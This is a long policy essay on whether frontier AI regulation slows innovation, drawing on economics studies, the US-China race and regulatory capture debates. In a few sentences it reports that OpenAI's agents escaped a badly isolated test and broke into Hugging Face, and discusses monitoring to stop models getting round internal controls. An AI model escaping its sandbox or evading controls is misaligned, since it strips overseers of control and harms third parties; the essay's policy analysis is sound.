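In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) measured the gap between what a company earns from its research and what society gains. They studied American companies from 1981 to 2001, separating the knowledge that a company's research gave to others from the customers it took from rivals. Extra research returned about 21% to the company that paid for it and about 55% to society as a whole.

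Suppose a new model would cost $1.2 billion to build, earn its developer $1 billion and bring other people another $1 billion of benefits. The developer will not build it, and society forgoes $800 million in net benefits. A rule that raised the cost further would make the shortage of such projects worse. But if the model also carried accident risks with an expected harm to outsiders of $900 million, society would be $100 million better off without it. Whether the market builds too much or too little depends on the size of the benefits to others relative to the expected harm.

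A race between developers can change this result. If a rival would finish an equivalent model three months later, the first developer gives society access only three months earlier, but may win customers worth billions. Most of that reward comes at the rival's expense. The industry can therefore create large spillovers even when each company has too strong a reason to hurry. The average in Bloom and colleagues' study includes many industries without such a race, so it may overstate how much society would lose if frontier developers slowed down a little.

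Rules can also steer innovation in the wrong direction. Bryan and Teodoridis use nuclear power as their example. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of reactor types, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting only applications for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors came to dominate the world market, although experts at the time did not think they were the most promising design for efficiency or safety. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this dominance more to the US Navy, which had developed light-water reactors for submarines, and to government subsidies. So safety rules were probably only one cause.

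Bryan and Teodoridis warn against limiting the size of AI models, because there is growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align with their users' intentions. A size limit could therefore prevent the development of safer systems. This is a good argument against rules that prescribe a technical approach. It is weaker against a duty to report test results, which leaves the design to the developer, although an agency that required outdated tests would still waste researchers' time.

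### Four ways to slow innovation

A rule can add compliance costs, delay releases, discourage companies from starting projects, or drive their work abroad. The best evidence on these effects comes from other industries, most of which look very different from frontier AI, with its handful of developers.

Compliance spending is the easiest cost to measure, but no developer or regulator appears to have published a reliable figure for the new frontier AI laws in California and New York. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. In a study supporting the European Commission's assessment of its proposed AI Act, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000 a year for each high-risk system. They assumed systems that cost about €170,000 to develop, such as software for screening job applicants, so their estimate is of little use for estimating the cost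 for frontier models.

As a rough estimate, a developer that needed 200 full-time compliance staff at $500,000 each would spend $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. Even if the cost were five times higher, Anthropic could afford it. But staff time may matter more than money, because the people who can evaluate a frontier model are scarce and could otherwise be doing safety research.

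Delay can do much more harm, and the best evidence comes from medicine. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approval times fell sharply. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to new drugs brought patients and companies gains equivalent to between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. At most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that the agency approved during this period and later withdrew for safety reasons, so the estimated benefit of earlier approval was at least two and a half times the harm.

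This is strong evidence that slow approval does harm, but regulators sped up by hiring more staff, and they kept reviewing drugs. For AI, the evidence supports funding a well-staffed agency at least as much as having none. The comparison is also limited, because a dangerous drug mainly harms the patients who take it and the agency can withdraw it, whereas an AI model could do much of its harm to people who never use it, and an agency may be unable to withdraw it.

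How much a waiting period slows innovation also depends on what the developer may do during it. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build and the law adds a three-month wait before public release. If the developer can build the next model during the wait, every generation reaches the public three months later, and the delay does not grow. If the developer must also wait before using a model to build its successor, each generation takes nine months. After three years, the developer will have finished four generations instead of six.

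Amodei has suggested a rule of the second kind, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. He wants to slow progress at this stage. But unlike an ordinary release delay, such a rule would probably set progress back by a growing amount.

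Even a one-time delay could be expensive. Suppose AI makes a country's annual output grow by an extra $300 billion each year. A three-month delay would then leave output $75 billion lower every year, or $750 billion lower over a decade. If the only benefit of the delay were to help prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe, it would have to lower the probability of that catastrophe by at least 7.5 percentage points to be justified. This is the most persuasive form of the objection, but it assumes that a delay at the frontier postpones every economic benefit of AI.

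Projects that nobody starts are harder to count. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell from around 40 to around 16. But Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were less strict. The law probably discouraged a good deal of research, but other causes explain much of the decline.

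Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared because of the law, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using an economic model, they estimated that users lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run, not counting what they gained in privacy. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that were never made would have been very popular.

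A frontier developer has already spent billions and, unlike someone writing a phone app at home, will not close because it must file a safety report. But success in AI is also hard to predict, since few people in 2015 would have picked OpenAI as a future market leader. The app study is therefore stronger evidence against rules that cover every small developer than against rules for the existing leaders.

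Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used company records to study the many French labour regulations that begin when a company has 50 employees. They found that companies just below this threshold were noticeably less likely to innovate. When demand for their products rose, these companies also increased their innovation less than others did, since growth would have brought them under the regulations. The regulations acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced innovation by about 5.4%. The loss was mostly in small improvements, because companies with major inventions had enough to gain that they went ahead anyway.

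The leading developers are far above any threshold that Congress is considering, so the French effect would mainly concern companies just below it. If compliance cost $50 million a year and began at $500 million of revenue, a company earning $490 million would hesitate to launch a product that would bring in $20 million more. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties. The French result about major inventions is also reassuring, because a start-up with a real chance of overtaking OpenAI would be very unlikely to give up to avoid an audit.

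The evidence on whether regulation drives business abroad is mixed. In a 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared European start-ups with American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. The number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount per deal by 39.6%. Some of the investment Europe lost may have gone to America. The data end only a few months after the law took effect, when companies were still unsure what it required.

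Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that air-pollution laws led the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. Some activity moved, but most stayed. Frontier developers would find moving harder in some ways, because they depend on enormous data centres, a small group of researchers and American chips. A law can also apply to any company that sells in a country, wherever it trains its models. A developer could then escape the law only by leaving the market, and few would give up American customers. But a developer might withhold a product from a smaller country with strict rules.

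### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much danger a society should accept for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction in each year that people use it. Society chooses how many years to use AI, and once it stops, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

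Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes v to be about 6 today. The gain from the first year is then 10% of a year's consumption, and the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's, so society should go ahead. But v rises as people grow richer, because another purchase adds little to their lives while staying alive matters as much as ever. Society should stop when v reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

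How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves how much they value another dollar, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
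| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, a society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but with γ at 2, it should stop using AI after less than five years. People who agree completely about the technology can therefore disagree about whether to slow down, because they value wealth differently. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should not use AI at all, whatever γ is, since 2% of 6 is more than 10%.

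Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks from AI if it would also lower mortality, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra purchases. In the simplest case, someone with 40 years left to live who cared only about the expected number of years would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death for a treatment that would otherwise double those years. The seriously ill may therefore gain the most from fast progress in AI.

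The basic model leaves out the option of making AI safer. By the same formula, if safety work halved the yearly risk to 0.5% and γ were 2, society should use AI for 11 years and triple its consumption, instead of stopping after 4.5 years with 1.6 times as much. Safety work would then lead to more growth, which weakens the idea that every dollar or month spent on safety comes at the expense of innovation. The calculation doesn't show which rule would halve the risk, however, and nobody knows the true risk.

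### What a slowdown would give China

Even if Americans would be happy to wait, there is still the objection that slower development in the United States might let China lead, and that an authoritarian government could then control the most powerful technology. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, puts the American lead at six to nine months and warns that overregulation could lose it, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Some Democrats agree, including Liccardo (2026), who argues in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century.

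Sacks's estimate of the lead is reasonable. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months. In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. These figures may not conflict, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

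If US developers lost three months while Chinese ones continued at the same speed, a lead of six and a half months would shrink to three and a half. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that this calculation may exaggerate the loss, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that others have already shown to work, and sometimes obtain stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about seven months more than with it.

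The effect on America's lead depends on the type of rule. If American companies kept building new models but waited an extra six months to release them, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real lead and perhaps widen it. A limit on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last. These are one analyst's projections, which assume that companies can protect unreleased models from spies, and no country has tried either policy.

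tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a similar distinction between what Chinese companies can do with their own resources and what they get from the United States. They consider distillation especially important because it may account for much of China's progress and looks relatively easy to reduce. But Chinese companies also innovate. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap*, reports that US agencies have accused six of them of training on American models, while analysts think greater efficiency explains part of their progress.

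Access to chips probably matters more to America's AI lead over China than most safety rules would. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Nearly a quarter of China's supply comes from remote access to computers abroad, and a further fifth comes from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If the United States cut off both sources completely, and the 16-fold figure includes them, its advantage would grow to about 29-fold. If a safety rule instead made American developers raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, as in one of Gan's examples, the advantage in the remaining computing power would fall only to about 13-fold.

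The US government has already begun to restrict remote access. In November 2026 it proposed requiring data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get a licence before providing advanced American chips to customers in China and other rival countries, according to Business Standard. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has said it will train its models more slowly, Hindustan Times reports. But Chinese companies may be able to rent computers in countries the rule would not cover, such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and some have large stocks of chips.

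Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor the United States can control. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from tighter controls, but the figures on computing power support its view. The Trump administration's policy also shows that opposition to AI regulation has limits. The chip rule imposes licences and delays on American technology for security reasons, even though Nvidia and other American companies lose sales.

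Amodei accepts part of the China argument, and has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the answer is always "larger", the China argument rules out every slowdown, however large the lead. A supporter of the argument could avoid this by naming a sufficient lead in advance, such as 12 months, and accepting stricter rules once the United States reached it.

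Supporters of oversight face a harder problem with Chinese models, which would remain outside American law. Most of China's leading companies let anyone download their best models for free, so a criminal stopped by an American safeguard could use a Chinese model of similar ability about six months later. An American rule may prevent this kind of misuse only for as long as American models stay ahead. Hospitals and software companies could use those months to repair weaknesses, but only if someone warned them. American law would be more useful against accidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which began inside an American developer.

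A treaty that slowed both countries would solve the problem in theory. Chatham House, a British research institute, considers an enforceable treaty politically impossible at present, partly because China cannot accept inspectors seeing confidential model weights.

### What a narrow rule would delay

Congress could limit the rules to the largest developers. Anthropic has drafted a bill based on its policy framework, which covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause damage above $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a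 model escaping its developer's control, and officials would have to persuade a federal judge. The bipartisan Frontier Act would vary audit requirements with a company's revenue and resources.

Under rules this narrow, most AI companies would not need permission, but the threshold must still use a suitable measure. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* warns that a fixed limit on computing power becomes "a time bomb", because better chips will eventually let small companies exceed it. It argues for using revenue instead, since a company with large sales can usually afford lawyers. But a rich laboratory could build a dangerous model before selling anything. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover many such laboratories, though one that spent $900 million would fall below the threshold.

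A narrow rule would also leave existing models on sale, which matters because most of the economic gains from a technology come from using it. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, shows how slowly those gains can arrive. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before electricity made their factories much more productive, and the largest gains came in the 1920s. If companies are similarly slow to reorganise around AI, a three-month delay to the newest model will hardly affect most of them.

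In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost $750 billion over a decade because it postponed all the gains from AI. If only a tenth of the gains depended on having the newest model, the cost would be $75 billion, and to break even the delay would need to reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by only 0.75 percentage points. The true share is unknown, but it is probably higher in drug discovery or mathematics, where a better model might solve a problem that no existing one can.

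Accidents also hold back innovation, because a single safety failure can lead a country to stop using a whole technology. After the accident at the Fukushima power station in 2011, Japan had shut down all its nuclear reactors by May 2012, including those that had harmed nobody. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that electricity prices rose, people heated their homes less and more of them died in very cold weather.

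A serious AI accident might provoke a similar reaction, but the chance of preventing one is a weak argument for a rule that causes long delays. If an accident would lead governments to halt frontier development for two years, a rule that delayed development by three months would have to cut the chance of such an accident by 12.5 percentage points to save as much time as it lost. A reporting duty that delayed development by three days would need to cut that chance by only about 0.4 points.

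## The objection that rules protect large companies

A reporting duty that takes a leading developer three days could take a start-up months because it has no compliance department. Some critics of premise 6 think large companies know this and ask for regulation partly to hold back smaller rivals. If they are right, the public could face higher prices and fewer choices because of safety rules, and get little safety in return.

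Regulatory capture, the idea that regulation can come to serve the companies it regulates, goes back to the economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in his best-known article.

### Stigler's theory

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A subsidy attracts new companies that want a share of it, so an established industry often prefers a rule that keeps newcomers out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not approved a new major one since its creation in 1938.

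Voters put up with such rules because each voter loses little. If a rule takes $10 a year from each of 100 million customers and splits the money equally among five companies, each company gains $200 million. The companies will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, and few customers will object to it. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

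An industry can also use rules against a competing technology. In the early 1930s American railways were losing freight to trucks, and every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Protecting roads doesn't explain the difference, since a heavy truck does the same damage wherever it stops. But Stigler found that states with better roads tended to allow heavier trucks, so the public's interest in its roads probably had some influence on the limits too.

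Large, established companies do not always win in politics. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8%. In 1978 Congress voted to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over new airlines, although most of the big airlines wanted to keep it. These cases support the criticism, made in a later ProMarket assessment, that Stigler's most famous line is overstated.

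### How capture could happen in AI

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, officials have not been captured if a company persuades them to adopt a good rule, or if they adopt a bad rule they thought of themselves.

AI companies could support rules that raise their rivals' costs, as the railways did. But regulatory capture can also happen when nobody wants to exclude a rival, because a regulator depends on the industry for staff and knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this is especially likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies.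 The information asymmetry in premise 4 is therefore also a reason to worry about who will explain companies' disclosures to the government.

Wei and colleagues describe some of these connections. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Companies have also helped pay for technical staff in Congress. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation. Industry influence could explain this, but it could also be that people who understand a technology write better rules for it.

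Companies can also lobby to weaken rules or prevent them altogether. If a legislature drops a useful safety law because the industry objects, it serves the companies instead of the public, as it would by passing a law to exclude their rivals. Opposing every rule therefore doesn't prevent capture. In France, Cédric O, a former minister, joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the European Union's AI Act. Mistral was far smaller than the American developers, so the largest companies are not the only ones with this kind of influence.

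In early 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered much. One said that developers had no reason to seek protection because they had not yet turned AI into a successful business. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

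The first of these reasons is out of date, since the leading developers now have billions of dollars in revenue. At the frontier, the cost of training is still a much larger obstacle than the cost of compliance. A $10 million compliance bill would add 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run. But Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks competitive models are getting cheaper to build, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. If a competitive model ever cost only $20 million, the same bill would add 50%.

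The interviews record what experts feared but don't measure how often it happened. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and the sample was small and not random. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to shape public debate and to evade or reinterpret existing laws. Companies and politicians most often justified them by arguing that regulation stifles innovation.

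Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency but say their study does not measure how much of it occurs. Such a count depends heavily on what the researchers include. Someone who says that regulation stifles innovation may be protecting a company's profits or may be drawing on the studies of drug approval and phone apps, and a news report will rarely show which.

### What a fixed cost does to companies of different sizes

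Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year in audits, lawyers and reports. The table shows how heavily this would burden companies of different sizes, and what changes if the law covers only those with revenue of at least $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Share of revenue with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
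| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $490 million | 2% | 0% |
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |

Without a threshold, the smallest company would probably close. If that company would otherwise have taken $30 million of profit from the largest, the largest would pay $10 million to comply with the law and still come out $20 million ahead. With the threshold, the smallest company stays in business, and the largest pays $10 million and gains nothing. A company that wanted to use the law against start-ups would therefore oppose the threshold.

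But the threshold gives companies just below it a reason not to grow, as the French rules that begin at 50 employees do. A company that keeps 20% of its revenue as profit earns about $100 million on revenue of $499 million. Once its revenue reaches $500 million, the law costs it $10 million, and its revenue has to grow to about $550 million for its profit to recover.

Phasing in the cost would solve this. If the bill rose steadily from nothing at $500 million in sales to $10 million at $1 billion, each extra dollar of sales would add 20 cents to profit and two cents to the bill, so growth would always leave the company with more profit after the bill. A law could phase in the cost by requiring shorter audits of smaller developers, or the government could pay part of it.

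Exempt companies may face some of the burden anyway. The law firm Baker Botts expects questions about safety testing and incident reporting to shape future contracts with AI vendors. If hospitals begin to demand an audit from every supplier because the largest ones have one, even a start-up that the law exempts will have to pay for an audit or lose the sale.

A revenue threshold does not solve a problem for open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models. The newsletter AI Central argues that they cannot accept embedded evaluators because they have no central organisation for the evaluators to join. This is true of some volunteer projects, but Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek are companies with offices and employees, and an evaluator could examine their models before release.

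Developers that publish a model's weights face their main difficulty after release, when they can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. A law that required all developers to monitor use and be able to withdraw their models would in effect ban large companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models. Some supporters of oversight would welcome that, but it would also remove a cheap alternative to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Legislators should therefore decide openly whether to impose such a ban, and not leave it to a clause about monitoring.

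### The accusation against companies that ask for rules

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

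Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, but Fortune (2025) notes that his firm had invested in the company. Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks had earned much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Nearly everyone in this argument stands to gain or lose from the rules, so their opinions of one another's motives are weak evidence.

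Ferguson made a more precise accusation in September 2026, after Dario Amodei proposed that the government let competing developers coordinate a slower pace. Ferguson said that companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption from competition law are seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

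Combining rules with an antitrust exemption deserves suspicion. Stigler listed control over new entrants and help with price-fixing among the main favours that industries seek from the state. Rules could provide that control, and an exemption that let companies meet and coordinate could make price-fixing easier. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

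Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which is less than this criticism implies. He may not have needed even that. Several experts pointed out that competition law already lets companies share information about cybersecurity, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. The law is less clear on agreements to slow development, which go further than conversations about safety.

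The strongest evidence for the objection is that large developers tend to support rules that match what they already do. A former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues how a company asks the government to make its existing practices compulsory, so that it avoids new expenses while its competitors have to catch up.

AI Central sees the same strategy in the White House accord of September 2026. AI Central says all six signatories already had the safety teams, outside evaluations and board supervision that the accord describes. The accord says its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" later. If Congress codified them, the signatories would have written the law in advance and would already comply with it, while a new developer would have to set up all of these measures from scratch.

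AI Central claims that none of the proposed remedies deals with what went wrong at OpenAI, where agents escaped from a badly isolated test. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* weakens that claim. It reports that in August OpenAI had asked the state to require this kind of protection, including monitoring models during training and testing and stronger security to stop them from getting round internal controls.

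### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI opposed SB 53, California's law on frontier models, but later asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the company also dropped its opposition to four California bills. The governor signed two of them the next day, creating what AI Central calls the first state framework for independent AI auditing.

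This history is evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted regulation to protect its lead. OpenAI was already the best-known developer when it opposed these rules, and they would have burdened smaller rivals then too. The obvious change in 2026 was that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. After that, supporting stricter rules could help repair its reputation and perhaps soften the response of officials and courts.

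A less flattering explanation is that the accident reduced what the rules would cost OpenAI. The company was already extending its own monitoring in August, so a law requiring this would have added little to its expenses. But among its competitors, the law would mainly have burdened other companies that train very large models, such as Google and Anthropic, rather than start-ups.

Supporting a bill can also give a company a say in its details. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI negotiated over a chatbot law that could become a national standard. A company that only opposes a bill has less influence over its wording if the bill passes.

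Anthropic's draft federal bill covers only the largest developers, so it would do little to hurt start-ups. It would do more to protect developers from government, because it would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would prevent every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. There are good arguments for a single national standard, which would also save small companies from studying 50 sets of rules. But if the federal duties turned out weaker than the state laws they replaced, the bill would fit the experts' fear of weak regulation better than Sacks's accusation.

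Other parts of the industry have spent heavily to prevent strict rules. Birhane and colleagues say that Andreessen Horowitz, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI formed a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, which pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Andreessen Horowitz funds start-ups, which might suffer most from compliance costs. But Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that such costs are supposed to protect, so their leaders' involvement is hard to explain if large developers generally see regulation as a useful barrier. Brockman has also supported some regulation, having written OpenAI's proposal for shared safety standards with Sam Altman.

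Developers have also settled for less than they publicly demanded. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes how their executives went to Washington in late September 2026 to endorse self-regulation while California's governor was deciding which AI bills to sign. Several of these companies had spent the month calling for binding federal rules. They may have accepted the self-regulation accord because it was the most that President Trump would offer, but it also required very little of them.

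*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, yet it finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It gives more weight to the risk of lobbying by other groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, schools, doctors and media companies. A medical association, for example, might press an AI safety agency to stop chatbots from giving health advice. A law that confined the agency to catastrophic risks would give such groups less to lobby for.

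### Telling the motives apart

A company can want regulation for its own benefit without wanting to exclude anyone. In the race models, each developer would prefer a slower, safer race but loses ground if it slows down alone, so it has a reason to ask for a rule that also binds its competitors. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who helped develop one of these models, says companies may support common rules because they "reduce pressure to sacrifice safety".

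This explanation also means that racing while asking for a law against racing does not prove a developer's bad faith, though critics often treat it as proof. A company that sincerely wanted a common rule would do the same, so other behaviour is better evidence of a developer's motives.

| What to look for | A company that wants to hold back rivals | A company that wants a common limit |
|---|---|---|
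| Exemptions for small developers | Opposes them | Accepts them, at least for less capable models |
| Rules that cost it more than its rivals | Resists them | Accepts some of them |
| Private lobbying | Seeks details that suit its existing practices | Asks for rules as strict as those it supports in public |
| A change in its position in the race | Loses interest in a speed limit when it falls behind | Still supports the limit |

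Anthropic's draft does well on the first test. The second is harder to judge, because Anthropic would have to accept audits but has already invited evaluators in. On the third, Wei and colleagues report that many companies support AI regulation much less in private than in public, but their evidence predates the events of 2026. The last test will take time to apply. If Anthropic fell a year behind Google and still wanted to limit the pace of research, few people could say it was protecting a lead.

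None of these tests would fully settle the matter, because a company can support the same law for either motive. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the race becomes more dangerous as more companies join it. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-developed the model, suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for the remaining companies. An established developer could sincerely believe that such policies reduce the danger and also profit from them.

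A supporter's selfish motives do not make a rule bad or refute other people's arguments for it. Economists call alliances between selfish and principled supporters "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Churches did so for moral reasons, and illegal sellers did so because the bans removed their legal competition.

Suppose a safety rule prevents an expected $500 million of harm a year and costs $100 million in compliance. It also drives out some small developers, so customers pay $150 million more. Of that, $90 million becomes extra profit for the large company that proposed the rule, and the other $60 million is a net loss to society. Society is still $340 million better off, even if the company cared only about its extra profit.

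A better version of the rule may be available, however. If exempting small developers would keep prices down without reducing safety, society would gain at least $400 million, and the sponsor would lose its extra profit. Because the sponsor is selfish, legislators should look for improvements in the parts of its proposal that burden competitors but do little for safety.

Even a good rule may give large companies some advantage, a view that the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022) attributes to Sam Peltzman, the economist who studied the 1962 drug law. The bank safety rules that Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis led many small banks to close. Testing a new drug costs a small inventor more, relative to its size, than an established company, but few people would conclude that drugs should go on sale without tests.

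### Safeguards against capture

Legislators can make regulatory capture less likely, but a safeguard against one form of it can encourage another. For example, a revenue threshold protects start-ups from a rule that large companies designed, but it also gives every company near the threshold a reason to lobby for a higher one. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that in Europe, industry tried to raise the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as advanced, so that fewer models would fall under the strictest rules.

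How much regulation protects large companies also depends on the regulator's powers. The Civil Aeronautics Board was valuable to established airlines because it could refuse to license new ones. An agency that can only demand test results and publish them is much less useful to a company that wants to exclude a rival. This is a reason to begin with reporting duties and to require approval before release only where the danger clearly justifies it.

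Public money can reduce a regulator's dependence on the industry. Wei and colleagues recommend more funding for government expertise, publicly owned computing resources and independent researchers. Developers could still pay through a compulsory levy, provided they could not decide how the agency spent it or threaten to withdraw it. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in the first half of 2026, would raise about $33 million a year. The agency would still have to compete with private companies for staff who could spot a misleading test.

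Open standard-setting would let smaller developers, academics and campaigners challenge technical rules before they became binding. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study thought that influence mattered most before a bill existed, because the first draft determines what everyone else argues about. Anthropic sent its draft to members of Congress privately. If legislators had to publish any draft they received from a company, its competitors could look for self-serving clauses. But consultation takes time, and well-funded companies can send more experts to more meetings than anyone else.

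Limits on moving between industry and government have a similar drawback. A two-year ban on working for a developer after leaving the agency would make officials less likely to try to please a future employer, but it would also discourage some of the few people who understand frontier models from joining. Higher public salaries would help, as would ethics officers who know the industry well enough to recognise a conflict of interest. One expert said that governments often lack such officers.

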